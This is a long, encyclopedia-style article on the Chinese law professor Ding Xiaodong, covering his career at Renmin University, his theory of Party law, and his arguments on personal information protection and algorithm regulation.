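# Ding Xiaodong: career and work on data, algorithm and AI law

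## Education, appointments and the Institute of Future Rule of Law

Ding Xiaodong (丁晓东) is a Chinese legal scholar who writes on personal information, algorithms and artificial intelligence. Ding is a professor at the law school of Renmin University of China in Beijing and has served as deputy director of the university's Institute of Future Rule of Law (未来法治研究院), a research institute for law and technology. Much of Ding's work is about how the law should protect people when companies and governments collect their data, whether by giving each person rights to enforce or by having the state supervise the collectors. Ding came to that problem from constitutional theory and has since worked on related ones, including copyright in the output of AI systems.

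The public record of Ding's career consists mostly of the one- or two-line author notes that law journals print about contributors, plus a few pages from the institute and its partners. Such notes are good evidence that a person held a title on a given date, but they seldom give degree years or promotion dates, and Ding's omit several basic facts about him.

### Education

The fullest account of Ding's training is a single line accompanying Ding's *Personal Data Protection*, an English-language article that *Frontiers of Law in China* published on 9 October 2018. The line lists the law school of Peking University, a J.S.D. from Yale Law School, and an associate professorship at Renmin.

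The J.S.D., or Doctor of the Science of Law, is a research doctorate, unlike the J.D., the three-year degree that most American lawyers take before they practise. J.S.D. candidates already have a law degree, often from another country, and usually spend a year on a master's degree (LL.M.) before writing a supervised dissertation. Shi Jingxia, another Renmin law professor, followed this path at Yale. According to the International Insolvency Institute's *Professor Jingxia (Josie) Shi*, the LL.M. took ten months, from August 2006, and the J.S.D. almost four years, with one supervisor and two readers for a dissertation on free trade and cultural diversity. Ding presumably did something similar, but Ding's author notes don't give the years at Yale, the dissertation title or the supervisor's name.

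The Peking entry is vaguer because it lists the school without a degree. Ding most likely studied law there before leaving for Yale, but the entry is equally consistent with a bachelor's degree, a master's or a doctorate. Notes in *The Jurist* (法学家), a law journal at Renmin, describe Ding as 法学博士, "doctor of law", which the English version translates as "Ph.D. in Law". A Yale J.S.D. would fit the Chinese phrase, so the label neither proves nor rules out a second doctorate from Peking.

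None of these notes names a book or a translation by Ding. The works that can be dated from them are all journal articles.

### Appointments at Renmin

Ding was on the Renmin faculty by 3 June 2018, when the law school and Indiana University's Robert H. McKinney School of Law held a student forum in Beijing on the challenge the digital world poses to law. The programme, IU McKinney's *2018 International Forum for Law Students* (2018), lists Ding as associate professor and deputy director of the "Renmin Law & Technology Institute", one of several English names for the Institute of Future Rule of Law. The year Ding joined the faculty and any earlier posts are unknown.

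Three papers published between late 2018 and November 2021 list Ding as an associate professor. *个人信息私法保护的困境与出路* (roughly, "Private-law protection of personal information: predicament and way out") appeared in the last 2018 issue of the *Chinese Journal of Law*. *The Dual Attributes of Personal Information and Behaviorism Regulation* followed in January 2020, and *The Jurist* published *On the Highlights, Characteristics and Application of Personal Information Protection Law* in November 2021. Ding wrote the last paper with Wang Liming, a professor of civil and commercial law at Renmin.

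On 12 March 2024 the institute posted an English abstract of Ding's *Deconstruction and Reconstruction of Copyright* (2024), with a biographical line listing Ding as a professor, a doctoral supervisor (a member of staff who may take on doctoral students) and deputy director of the institute. The promotion to full professor therefore came between November 2021 and March 2024. It may have come slightly earlier, because authors often supply their notes some months before an issue comes out.

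Ding's most recent dated title is professor at the law school, given in the note to *From the Internet, Personal Information to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article on tort law in the January 2025 issue of *The Jurist*. The note omits the institute, but this does not show that Ding had left it. The Chinese note to Ding's January 2020 article lists both the law school and the institute, while the English note lists only the law school, so the journal had already omitted the affiliation while Ding held it. Ding is documented as deputy director in June 2018 and March 2024, and probably held the post continuously between those dates. The available notes stop in January 2025, so they do not establish whether Ding still holds it in late 2026.

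Ding Xiaodong, who has a Yale degree and has published articles on data, is easy to confuse in English-language searches with Ding Xiangshun, a professor at the same law school who also has an American research doctorate in law. Ding Xiangshun's is from Indiana, and the dissertation, defended in March 2019, was on the reform of legal education in Northeast Asia, according to IU McKinney's *Professor Ding Xiangshun, LL.M. '06, Successfully Defends Dissertation* (2019). Their earlier degrees also differ. IU McKinney's *Xiangshun Ding* lists a bachelor's and a master's from Jilin University and a doctorate from Renmin in 2000. Indiana's part in the 2018 student forum adds to the confusion, because both Dings appear in that law school's documents.

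### The institute

The Chinese name 未来法治研究院 translates literally as "institute for the future rule of law". The institute has also been called the Law and Technology Institute in English, and its web address still contains the initials LTI. Ding's biographies list the same post under both names.

The institute was operating by June 2018, when Ding was already deputy director. Its founding date and founding purpose are less clear, and its activities are the best guide to its purpose. On 25 November 2018 it held a summit in Beijing on the digital economy and the future rule of law, jointly with the JD Legal Research Institute. Fang (2019), in *The First Summit on "Digital Economy and Future Rule of Law"*, reports that the two bodies released a "blue book" there on the rule of law on the internet. In China, a blue book is a survey of a field that a research body publishes, often once a year.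 Wang Liming, then executive vice president of the university, and Long Yu, general counsel and chief human resources officer of JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers, chaired the organisation that drafted it.

The institute worked closely with industry from early on. This is relevant because Ding writes on the duties of companies that hold personal data, and JD.com is such a company. But it is weak grounds for doubting Ding's independence. Fang's summary of the event does not mention Ding, and an article Ding published the month before recommended protecting personal data through consumer protection law and public law rather than contract, which a retailer would be unlikely to favor.

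The institute's research extends beyond data protection. Its researcher Guo Rui works on company law, financial regulation, human rights and the ethics of artificial intelligence, and directs a Center for Social Responsibility and Governance. Guo also sits on the artificial intelligence subcommittee of China's national committee for information technology standards, according to the Future Forum, a Chinese science organisation. Through members like Guo, the institute has some contact with the people who write technical standards, as well as with companies.

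There is no record of what a deputy director does there day to day, though the title implies a share in running the institute. Ding used the title publicly at the 2018 forum, as discussant for the opening session on legal theory and rules. Ding responded to four students, who had fifteen minutes each. One spoke on the difficulty AI causes for the basic divisions of French private law, and another asked whether the law should class an AI system as a person, property or something else. The other two covered online hate speech and the rules of digital trade. A separate session on intellectual property included a talk on AI and the author's place under the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. Ding was not the discussant for that session but published on the same subject six years later.

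### Research grants

Public funders have paid for research by Ding, or by teams that include Ding, according to the grant acknowledgements that Chinese journals usually print with articles. Ding's 2018 article in the *Chinese Journal of Law* is an interim result of project 18BFX198 of the National Social Science Fund, the state's main fund for such research. The project is titled (in translation) "Research on the protection of personal information and the ownership of company data against the background of big data".

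That title joins two problems that lawyers often keep apart: what a company owes the people whose information it gathers, and what rights the company can claim over that information, for instance against a rival that copies its database. The answers constrain each other. If users owned the information about them outright, for example, a company could hardly own the collection. The 2018 article belongs to the part of the project that concerns individuals.

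Ding's 2025 article on tort law acknowledges another project of the same fund, 23&ZD154, on the system of basic categories of digital law in contemporary China. This is a "major project", whereas 18BFX198 was a "general" one. The acknowledgement establishes that the article counts towards the project, but not that Ding leads it. Ding's papers also acknowledge project 2022ZD0120100 of the science ministry, so the support has come from both a science and technology budget and a social sciences budget.

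### Private law, public law and the PIPL

Almost everything Ding has written on data assumes the distinction between private and public law, which Chinese lawyers learn in their first year. Private law governs dealings between parties whom the law treats as equals. It includes contract, property and tort (the law of compensation for wrongful harm), and Ding identifies its principles as the equality of the parties and their freedom to arrange their own affairs. The person who has been wronged must enforce it. For example, a patient whose clinic leaks a diagnosis has to discover the leak, sue the clinic and show what harm the leak did.

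Public law covers how the state acts and how it regulates everyone else. Under a public-law rule, an authority could order the clinic to secure its records before anything leaked, and fine it for failing to do so, without any patient going to court. Consumer law falls between public and private law. It covers bargains between private parties but favours the buyer, because the seller knows more and writes the terms.

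Chinese law came to address personal information gradually, through private law. According to Ding, the General Principles of Civil Law of 1986 contained no right to privacy. In 1988 the Supreme People's Court instructed judges to treat spreading a person's private affairs as an injury to reputation if it caused some damage. The Tort Liability Law of 2009 made privacy a separate civil right. In 2017, Article 110 of the General Provisions of the Civil Law gave natural persons a right to privacy, while Article 111 protected their personal information without calling this a right. The 2020 Civil Code covers both subjects in a chapter of its book on personality rights, which include rights to one's name, likeness and reputation.

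China's national legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), the country's general statute on the subject, on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November. Lu Qing, in *数字时代的身份构建及其法律保障*, describes its passage as a milestone. According to Wang and Ding's overview, published two weeks after the law took effect, the PIPL widens the range of information protected by law and adds to the duties of "processors", the organisations that handle it. They say it also sets strict rules for sensitive information, binds state bodies as well as companies, sets out individuals' rights at length and improves their remedies. Wang Qinghua, in *个人信息权的体系化解释* (2022), lists these rights: to know about and decide on the processing of one's information, to consult and copy it, to have it corrected or deleted, to move it to another service, and to seek a remedy if a processor refuses.

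Scholars disagreed over what kind of law the PIPL is. Wang Qinghua, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, reads it as mainly public law, citing its legislative basis, drafting and regulatory measures, and regards the rights in it as a new kind of public-law right. Mei Xiaying, in *社会风险控制抑或个人权益保护* (2022), finds that it has two purposes, protecting individual interests and controlling risks to society at large. In Mei's view, the Civil Code had already made personal information a private interest, and lawyers might read the PIPL the same way and overlook its second purpose.

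Wang Qinghua cites Ding as a representative of the scholars who favoured the public-law model before the PIPL passed, and Ding's 2018 articles support this. However, in a joint article, Wang Liming and Ding call the Civil Code the foundation of the PIPL and want courts to apply the two together, as one would expect from a civil lawyer. These positions are compatible, since one can prefer regulation as a method and still accept that a new statute rests on an existing code. But Ding was an associate professor writing with a much more senior civil lawyer, and there is no way to tell which of them wrote that passage, so Ding's sole-authored articles are a safer guide.

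## From constitutional theory to personal information law

### How the Party understands law

Before turning to data, Ding wrote about what law means in a one-party state. In *Law according to the Chinese Communist Party*, an English-language article in *Modern China*, Ding (2017) argues that the Party has its own understanding of law, in which law reflects the will of the Party and the people and is also a form of self-discipline for both.

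Ding contrasts this with two other views. Liberals hold that law should bind a government from outside, so that a court can strike down an official act whatever the ruling party wants. Supporters of the "unwritten constitution" view hold that China's real constitution includes rules that aren't in the constitutional text, chiefly the Party's charter and settled conventions about its leading role. One supporter, the Peking University law professor Jiang Shigong, describes China in *Chinese-Style Constitutionalism* (2014) as gradually becoming a "single-party constitutional state", in which the Party supplies the values behind the constitution and the constitution limits what the Party may do.

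Ding groups these views together because both treat law as positive norms (rules that somebody has laid down) that exist independently of politics, even though liberals mostly criticise the Party's role and Jiang defends it. Adding the Party charter to the constitution adds more rules, but still treats the constitution as a set of rules.

The Party, by contrast, thinks of "the people" as a political concept and of itself as their leader, which makes it unlike a party that competes for seats in a parliament. In *Law According to the Chinese Communist Party*, Ding concludes that the regime's legitimacy depends on whether the Party can keep supplying the political momentum to lead the people and represent them in the future. Ding also reports that the Party finds liberal theories of the rule of law self-contradictory and meaningless, but presents this as the Party's view, not a personal one.

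In *Party Leadership and Rule of Law in the Xi Jinping Era*, a Brookings Institution report, Horsley (2019) describes much the same doctrine from a critical standpoint. Under this doctrine, state law is the Party's will enacted through legislative procedure, so the Party obeys law that it has made. Horsley's concern is that the Party acts outside the law when the law gets in its way. Most Chinese people are protected by an increasingly sophisticated legal system, but the Party uses measures such as extra-legal detention against those it considers dangerous. If Horsley is right, the Party can suspend the self-discipline that Ding describes.

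Horsley also warns that bodies merging Party and state functions may escape judicial review. Horsley counts the Cyberspace Administration of China, which the PIPL makes responsible for coordinating personal information protection, among the Party-dominated bodies that also have a state identity. Advocates of public regulation of data in China therefore need to ask who holds the regulator to account, a question Ding's 2018 case for such regulation does not address.

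### The move to data

By late 2018 Ding was publishing on personal data in both English and Chinese. Ding is not known to have explained the move from constitutional theory. That year Ding had a post at the law-and-technology institute and a state grant for research on data. Both would have given Ding good reason to write on the subject, but they could equally have resulted from an interest Ding already had.

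The texts show that Ding brought a constitutional lawyer's questions to personal information law. The 2018 Chinese article discusses at length whether German constitutional rights bind private parties, and the 2020 article weighs personal information as a basic right against other people's freedom of speech. Ding's refusal in 2018 to separate a person's privacy from the community in which the person lives also somewhat resembles the Party's refusal to separate law from politics, which Ding described in 2017. But the 2017 article was about the Party's beliefs, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a single underlying theory.

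### Is there a private right to personal information?

Ding begins the article in the *Chinese Journal of Law* by saying that most Chinese scholars of the subject assumed personal information was the object of an exclusive private right, enforceable against anybody. Some classed it as part of personality, others as property, and others wanted a new right for it. They drew support from foreign law, which they thought had developed from a right to privacy into a right to personal information, but Ding argues that they had misread it.

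Accounts of American privacy law usually begin with Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, whose 1890 article led courts to treat invasions of privacy as torts. They continue with Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), which defined privacy as control over information about oneself. Ding points out that Westin was worried about computers in the hands of powerful institutions and hardly used the tort literature. Congress then passed laws for particular holders of records, including schools and federal agencies in 1974, cable companies in 1984, and later those holding drivers' records. These laws followed a 1973 federal report on "fair information practices", which said that nobody should keep secret record systems and that people should be able to see and correct their records. The laws do not apply to ordinary individuals or most companies. For companies in general, the Federal Trade Commission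 mainly checks whether they deceive consumers or break their own privacy promises.

German courts developed a right of personality that can be enforced against anyone, starting with a 1954 case about a reader's letter. Chinese scholars often add that two later cases on censuses created a right of "informational self-determination", under which nobody may collect a person's information without consent. Ding replies that those cases concerned a threat from the state, and that the court never applied the right against private parties. Ding attributes the rulings to Germany's Federal Supreme Court, but the 1983 census decision came from the Federal Constitutional Court, as Wang Qinghua notes. If anything, this correction strengthens Ding's argument, because a constitutional ruling on a state census is an even weaker precedent for a private-law right.

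The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to the protection of personal data, which Ding distinguishes from a right to the data itself. In a 2003 case about an Austrian rule requiring that senior officials' salaries be reported to an audit body, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the rule violated the officials' privacy. It did not treat the figures as something the officials could charge for. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data statute, also exempts people's use of data for purely personal or household activities.

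This is good evidence for the narrow conclusion that none of these systems lets a person forbid everyone else to hold information about them. It is weaker evidence that they rely on consumer and public law instead of individual rights. Ding concedes in a footnote that the GDPR generally strengthens people's control of their data. In *捍卫权利模式* ("Defending the rights model", 2022), Zhu Zhen, a legal theorist at Jilin University, lists the rights that the GDPR grants, including access, correction and erasure, and classes both the EU and the American approaches as rights models in a broad sense. Zhu does not think that a right has to be absolute or exclusive, so much of the disagreement is about what counts as a right.

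### Too much protection and too little

Ding argues that if China did create the exclusive right, it would protect people too much in ordinary life. If every acquisition of someone's information required consent, two friends discussing a third would be breaking the law, since people don't usually ask permission to gossip about someone, and few would consent to unflattering gossip. People would become isolated, unable to learn about others or deal with them normally.

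This is a strong objection to an unlimited right, but legislators can avoid it by limiting the right. Article 72 of the PIPL does so by exempting personal and family affairs. Peng (2023) limits the right differently in *The Substantial Distinction Between the Personal Information Right and Other Personality Rights*. Peng defends an independent right to personal information, but only for information that algorithms identify and in disputes where someone used algorithmic technology, so it doesn't cover gossip at dinner.

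Against companies the same right would protect too little, because companies get consent easily. They do so through notice and choice, the model in which a company discloses its data practices and the user accepts or refuses. Ding cites several American figures on how little people read the notices:

- In a 2006 study, 20% of respondents said they read privacy notices most of the time. Ding takes this from Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context* (2009).
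- In a survey that George Milne and Mary Culnan published in 2004, 4.5% said they always read them and 14.1% said they often did.
- An American who read the notice of every website they visited would need 244 hours a year, or about 40 minutes a day. This is a Carnegie Mellon estimate, which Ding cites from a 2012 article by Lorrie Faith Cranor.

The two surveys agree well, but both rely on self-reports and neither is about Chinese users. The 244 hours matter more to the argument because they suggest that skipping the notices is reasonable. Ding adds that people underestimate unfamiliar risks and that laypeople find the notices hard to understand. Clearer wording would help only a little, because people cannot foresee some later uses of their information when they click "agree". For example, a company might obtain information that someone had shared with a small circle, remove some of the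 identifying details and sell it to another firm for targeted phone calls.

The same example explains Ding's doubts about tort law. A tort suit works best when one identifiable wrongdoer has caused one identifiable harm. Here several companies have acted, and each step may be harmless on its own. Mei later argued similarly that courts in PIPL cases usually cannot find an economic loss, because misuse of information has only raised the probability of one.

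### Privacy in context

Ding proposes to look at the setting in which information moves, instead of drawing a fixed boundary around each person's information. He takes most of the theory from two American scholars. One of them, Robert Post, argued in 1989 that the privacy torts uphold a community's rules of civility, even though they seem to defend the individual against the group. Post's reason was that people can only have a private space or a personality within a community. Ding adopts Post's idea that the standard for privacy is social.

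Ding takes the idea of appropriate flow from Nissenbaum. On this view, modern technology threatens privacy because it changes how information travels, in ways that may be unfair. For example, a patient can properly share a diagnosis with a doctor, but the doctor cannot properly pass it on to the patient's employer. A rule that classed the diagnosis only as "private" or "public" would not capture this difference. Ding therefore wants the law to secure the reasonable flow of information in each setting. Members of a close-knit group share a good deal and expect little protection from one another, while people among strangers may expect complete anonymity.

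This is the origin of Ding's contextual regulation (场景化规制), which sets legal duties according to the setting in which data or a system is used. Ding later applied it to algorithms. In the English article of October 2018, Ding says its purposes are to make the flow of information fair and effective, to help individuals develop an independent personality, and to equip them to deal with risk. But expectations change as people get used to surveillance. If the law protects only what people in a given setting expect, a company that has watched its users for years may have lowered the standard. Ding would presumably answer that a flow must be reasonable as well as expected, but someone would still have to decide what is reasonable.

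Ding's remedy in the Chinese article relies partly on consumer law and partly on regulators. He would keep private law but remake it on the model of consumer protection. People would get specific rights, such as access and correction, in specific fields. Consumer associations could sue on behalf of many people, and public prosecutors could experiment with doing the same.

Public law would deal with risks that no individual can judge. Organisations holding sensitive information or very large amounts of it would have strict security duties modelled on Article 31 of China's Cybersecurity Law. Other companies would have to assess and prevent risks. Ding compares information security to a public good that the state has a duty to supply.

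### The "dual attributes" article

In January 2020 Ding turned to the constitutional side of the argument. Some scholars treat control of personal information as a basic right, while others think freedom of speech entitles people to obtain and discuss such information. Ding thinks both views are incomplete, because personal information concerns an individual and also circulates in society. Ding proposes "behaviourism regulation", in which the law regulates how people collect and use information in a given context, without first deciding whose information it is.

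The article does include an indirect right, the right to have one's interests related to personal information protected. This develops the distinction Ding drew in 2018 between a right to data protection and a right to data. Ding also presents the approach as a Chinese one that goes beyond those of Europe and the United States, which is a large claim for an idea that draws on so much American scholarship.

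Zhu objects to rights of this indirect kind. Zhu mainly criticizes Gao Fuping, who would replace individual control of information with social control, but the objection also applies to Ding's formula. Zhu draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that human dignity lies in the capacity to make claims on others. Someone with a right to personal information can make a claim against a company, while someone with only a right to protection has to wait for the legislature to impose duties and for officials to enforce them. Zhu adds that judges can derive new duties from a general right when technology changes.

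Ding can partly answer Zhu's objection, because a person can directly claim the access and correction rights proposed in 2018. This answer does not cover new situations for which the statute lists no right, and there Zhu's objection seems correct. But Zhu agrees with Ding on some important matters, including that private law may be an inefficient way to protect information online and that the statute should consist mainly of duties and prohibitions.

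### Did Ding's position change?

The 2021 article with Wang Liming is the main reason to think so. In 2018 Ding had written that it would be hard to deal with modern data processing by treating privacy as part of personality. Mei cites the joint article for nearly the opposite emphasis: that private law may properly protect personal information as a personality interest, that the PIPL should stay consistent with the Civil Code, and that private and public protection do not conflict. In the same essay Mei cites Ding's 2018 article for the contextual approach, so Ding's work appears on both sides of Mei's comparison.

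In the 2018 article, Ding was advising on a statute that did not yet exist. By the time of the 2021 article, the legislature had passed both the Code and the PIPL, and Wang and Ding were explaining how to apply them. Wang Liming also emphasizes the Code in a slide presentation of his own, *个人信息保护法的亮点与适用*, where he describes the private-law rules of the PIPL as special law and the Code as the general law behind them.

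The co-authors already had some common ground. In a 2018 footnote, Ding praised Article 111 of the General Provisions for stopping short of creating a right, and cited a commentary that Wang Liming had edited. Ding probably still objected to an exclusive right but had come to accept a larger role for the Civil Code, or at least was willing to sign a paper that gave it one. Ding's sole-authored book, *个人信息保护：原理与实践* ("Personal information protection: principles and practice"), also came out in 2021 and would be a better guide to Ding's own view at the time.

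### Readings of the PIPL

The PIPL does not settle the dispute. Its purposes under Article 1 include protecting "personal information rights and interests" (个人信息权益), a vaguer phrase than "right", and promoting the reasonable use of information. Article 2 forbids any organisation or individual to infringe those rights and interests, which sounds like the right against everyone that Ding opposed.

Civil lawyers can point to the Code for support. Cheng Xiao (2020), in *我国《民法典》个人信息保护制度的创新与发展*, says that one of the Code's main innovations is to define a person's interest in their information as a personality interest. Zhou Hanhua (2020), in *个人信息保护的法律定位*, replies that control over personal information is a new public-law right and that forcing it into civil-law categories produces contradictions. Ding had cited earlier work by Zhou as close to the 2018 proposals, but he does not share Zhou's emphasis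 on control.

Wang Qinghua bases the public-law reading on the drafting history. The third draft of the PIPL added "in accordance with the Constitution" to Article 1, a phrase that appears in neither the Cybersecurity Law nor the Data Security Law. A spokesperson for the legislature explained the addition by citing the constitutional clauses on human rights, personal dignity and the privacy of correspondence. Wang Qinghua infers that the PIPL rests on the Constitution and, contrary to Wang Liming, that the Civil Code is not its general law. But Wang Qinghua also describes the PIPL as centred on individual control and based on informed consent. On this reading, Ding was right about the kind of law China needed, but the legislature kept the emphasis on consent that he had criticised.

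Mei is closer to Ding's 2018 position. Mei sees consent as accepting a risk rather than licensing the use of something the person owns. Most of that risk comes from what the company does afterwards, so Mei wants controls in proportion to the danger, and finds the PIPL too lenient on facial recognition and too strict in letting relatives exercise rights over a dead person's information.

Zhang Xiang, a law professor at Peking University, shares many of Ding's doubts about notice and choice but still defends a right to personal information. In *个人信息权的宪法（学）证成* (2022), Zhang argues for a basic constitutional right that would protect the free development of personality rather than control over information. Such a right could guide both private and public law.

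Civil lawyers have also made some use of the contextual approach. In *敏感个人信息保护的基本问题* (2022), Wang Liming argues that courts should decide whether information is "sensitive" mainly by the statutory criteria, but should also consider the context.

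## How Ding would regulate algorithms

Ding was writing about algorithms before the 2018 articles on personal data. Shen Weiwei (2019), in *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The myth of the algorithmic transparency principle"), cites an article on algorithms and discrimination that Ding published in the journal 中外法学 (issue 6, 2017). According to its title, Ding's article starts from American affirmative action cases in education. Such cases are a subject for constitutional lawyers, so Ding may have moved from constitutional theory to technology partly through work on discrimination.

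The main English statement of Ding's position came five years later, in *On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms* (Ding, 2022). Ding says that algorithms challenge the right to an explanation, personal privacy and freedom, and equal protection. The three usual legal tools roughly match these concerns: algorithm disclosure (a duty to reveal how an automated decision system works), data empowerment (giving individuals rights over their data so that they can check those who process it), and rules against discrimination. Ding would keep all three but objects to applying them mechanically.

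### Why algorithms are not neutral

Ding describes algorithms as decision-making mechanisms for human-machine interaction, and concludes that they are not value-neutral and that the law should regulate them. On this description, the law deals with decisions that people and software make together. Suppose a bank uses a program to decide who gets a loan. Someone at the bank chose to predict repayment, picked the past loans the program learns from, and set the minimum score for a loan. If the bank changes that minimum, different people get loans, although the mathematics is the same.

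Some philosophers disagree, arguing that an algorithm consists of mathematical, cognitive and physical facts, none of which involves a value judgment. Huang Weiwen, a law professor at Guangdong University of Finance and Economics, reports their argument in *The Legal Nature of Algorithmic Trust* (2025) and replies that people make value choices at every stage, from collecting the data to producing the output. The philosophers may be right about a sorting routine in a textbook, but the law usually deals with algorithms that people are using.

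### What is wrong with the usual tools

Ding argues that disclosing an algorithm may be technically infeasible, may reveal nothing meaningful, may let users game the system, and may infringe intellectual property. Shen, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, had already made similar points in 2019, with examples.

On feasibility, Shen cites AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind. Its engineers were amateur players, so they could not explain every move it used to beat the champions. A system that keeps learning also changes after its owner has disclosed it. Disclosure may be meaningless because judges and the public can't read source code, and because a company can bury the important parts in redundant material. Google's search engine is the best example of sites gaming a disclosed algorithm. Google once published its criteria for ranking pages, but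 low-quality and malicious sites used them to climb the results, so it gradually stopped disclosing them. Lenders have relied on patents, copyright and trade secrets to resist disclosure.

The last two faults apply mainly to publishing an algorithm to everyone. A regulator or a court's expert could inspect it in confidence without helping anyone to game it. In 2017 the Association for Computing Machinery, the American professional body for computer scientists, accepted restricted disclosure of this kind for training data. The claim of infeasibility has also weakened. An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论* ("On the levels of algorithmic transparency"), points to rapid progress in explainable AI, which includes models designed to be understandable and methods for explaining a model's output afterwards.

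An also thinks arguments like Ding's leave out part of the value of transparency. Transparency helps people improve an algorithm or justify its results, but it also supports reasoned exchange and checks the power of those who run algorithms, so An considers it valuable in itself. If that is right, a disclosure that changes no decision may still be worth requiring. This doesn't mean everyone should see the source code, and An proposes a mix of soft, intermediate and strict rules.

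Ding criticises data empowerment as both too weak and too strong. Individuals find data rights hard to exercise, but if the rights are too extensive, big data and algorithms cannot work effectively. In 2018, Ding had objected on similar grounds to an exclusive right over personal information. Both objections can be true, because a right that most people never use may still be a serious obstacle when a determined minority uses it. For instance, if many borrowers who had defaulted deleted their records, a lender would train its model on a misleading sample.

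One way round the first problem is to turn the right into a duty. In *The Legitimacy and Realization of Right to Refusing Solely Automated Decision-making*, Wang Yuan (2022) reads the European requirement to keep a "human in the loop" as the processor's duty to intervene rather than an individual right. People would then have the protection even if they didn't know to ask for it.

Ding's objections to anti-discrimination rules are briefer. One is that discrimination also occurs without machines, which presumably means that a rule aimed only at software would miss the same bias in a human official. Another is that neutrality about a person's status is impossible. A program that never sees an applicant's sex, for example, may still infer it from shopping habits or employment history. Ding adds that social equality is hard to achieve. An algorithm that treats people equally does not remove the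 inequalities already in the data, but correcting for them requires taking status into account. The affirmative action cases pose the same dilemma. None of these objections justifies letting companies discriminate, and Ding doesn't claim that they do.

### Duties that depend on the setting

Ding attributes the faults of all three tools to lawmakers paying too little attention to the settings in which algorithms operate. An algorithm's nature may vary with who runs it, whom or what it affects, and the field in which it is used. Ding therefore wants algorithms regulated case by case to make them accountable, with specific rules on disclosure, data rights and discrimination that fit the setting. This approach extends the contextual view of privacy from information to decisions.

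For example, a risk score that a court consults at sentencing differs greatly, by Ding's criteria, from an online shop's product recommendations. The court exercises state power and the score may affect how long someone spends in prison, whereas the shop is a business and its recommendations affect what a shopper looks at next. COMPAS, a program used in American courts, produces such a risk score. According to Shen, it uses a person's traits and social background to estimate the risk of another offence within two years, and it rated a defendant called Eric Loomis as high risk.

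A defendant scored by an algorithm needs to know which factors it uses and how much each counts, because a lawyer cannot otherwise challenge the score. There is little risk of defendants gaming it, since they cannot change their past convictions. If the method is a trade secret, the court could let the defence and its expert examine it in confidence. If an online shop published its full ranking formula, sellers would exploit it as websites exploited Google's, and shoppers would get worse recommendations. A short account of the main factors would probably be enough for shoppers.

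Data rights work almost the other way round. A right to delete would ruin the risk score, because defendants would delete their convictions, but a right to correct false records is essential. The shopper can delete a browsing history without harming anyone, or switch the recommendations off. Rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other departments, which took effect on 1 March 2022, already require services to offer a convenient way to turn recommendations off, according to a commentary translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

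Under anti-discrimination rules, the court should test whether the score overestimates the risk for some groups more than for others. A shop that shows different clothes to men and women does much less harm, so it needs lighter rules. But if it starts using its predictions to set prices or offer credit, a mistake does the customer more harm. Huang gives the example of a shop that refuses to sell alcohol to customers with a high "pregnancy prediction score". Customers may resent the refusal even if the shop means well, and Huang suggests warning them instead, with their consent.

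Who runs an algorithm can matter as much as what is at stake. In *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*, an article on digital tools in government regulation, Zhang Qingbo (2025) proposes limiting the decisions that officials may automate, letting people refuse an automated decision, and requiring human checks, explanations and audit trails. Most of these duties would make sense for a score used by a court, but few would for a shop's recommendations.

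### Transparency or accountability afterwards

Shen agrees with Ding about most of the faults of disclosure but, unlike Ding, thinks the law should rely mainly on accountability after the event. Shen classes transparency as regulation before the event and would give it only a supporting role.

Shen argues that disclosure often fails to prevent harm even when experts can understand what is disclosed. The Heartbleed security flaw sat in open-source software for two years before anyone found it, and publishing a breath-alcohol tester's algorithm doesn't stop an officer from misusing the probe. Accountability can also work without much technical knowledge. When file-sharing programs spread pirated music and films, American courts at first focused on whether a program relied on a central server. By the 2005 *Grokster* case, they focused instead on whether its makers had contributed to infringement.

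The file-sharing example works well because record companies knew they were losing money and could afford to sue. Someone whom a program wrongly rates as dangerous may never find out why, and damages cannot give back time spent in prison. *Loomis* fits Shen's argument badly. Shen uses it to show that a defendant may doubt whether the court really followed the published algorithm, but also as a case in which the developer claimed trade secrecy. The algorithm must be disclosed before a defendant can doubt whether the court followed it.

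Shen's distinction between regulating before and after the event is also unclear. Shen says that the Association for Computing Machinery's seven principles mostly concern regulation after the event, and counts auditing and testing as such. But an organisation can test a model before using it, and an auditor needs records that date from before anything went wrong. Shen accepts that transparency is sometimes feasible, as with voting machines, so the disagreement with Ding is mostly about where to start. Shen starts from liability and adds disclosure where it helps, while Ding chooses among the tools according to the setting. Ding's approach seems better for a court's risk score, because a judge should be able to see a defect before passing sentence.

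### Trust and the right to an explanation

Article 24 of the PIPL requires automated decisions to be transparent, and entitles people to an explanation when a decision has a major effect on their rights and interests. Ding wrote about this right in *基于信任的自动化决策* ("Trust-based automated decision-making"), published in the first 2022 issue of the journal 中国法学. Huang counts the article among the representative Chinese work on trust in algorithms, and cites it for the view that rights and accountability rules for algorithms are more procedural than substantive. If the right to an explanation is read as procedural, a person refused a loan could ask for reasons, challenge them and get an answer, but wouldn't be entitled to the whole model. This would fit Ding's doubts about disclosure, though Huang's citation doesn't show that Ding limits the right this way.

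Huang's own theory treats trust as a relationship between the provider of an algorithm and its user. Trust is more than a feeling, because a company could produce the feeling by deceiving people. A user trusts an algorithm in Huang's sense when there is good reason to believe that it can do what the user wants (ability) and will do so for the user's purpose (intention), and when the provider has responded to the user on both points (cognition). Good rules on rights and accountability help to sustain the relationship but are not part of it.

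Huang's recommendations are compatible with Ding's in practice. Huang thinks providers should first give users a simple way to check an algorithm themselves. Experts, auditors and regulators should do it where users lack the skill or would find checking too burdensome. Huang also thinks that people who have no choice about using a system depend on it rather than trust it. Defendants can't choose another court's score the way shoppers can choose another shop, so trust is a poor basis for their right to an explanation, and the court owes them reasons whether or not they trust it.

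Kim and Routledge make a separate argument, based on trust, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*. They find it inadequate to treat informed consent as a single, complete transaction when companies put data to secondary uses. A right to an explanation could then help a person who agreed to one use of their data and later faces another. Ding had identified this gap in notice and choice in 2018.

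### Can companies and courts know the rules?

Ding's proposal for case-by-case regulation is probably better read as a call for rules made in advance for types of setting. Ding says that legislators can enact specific rules on this basis, and the article's keywords include "scenarios-based regulation". On this reading, people could know the law before an official or judge had looked at a particular system. The 2022 recommendation rules have this form, because they cover one kind of algorithm and require companies to provide a particular option.

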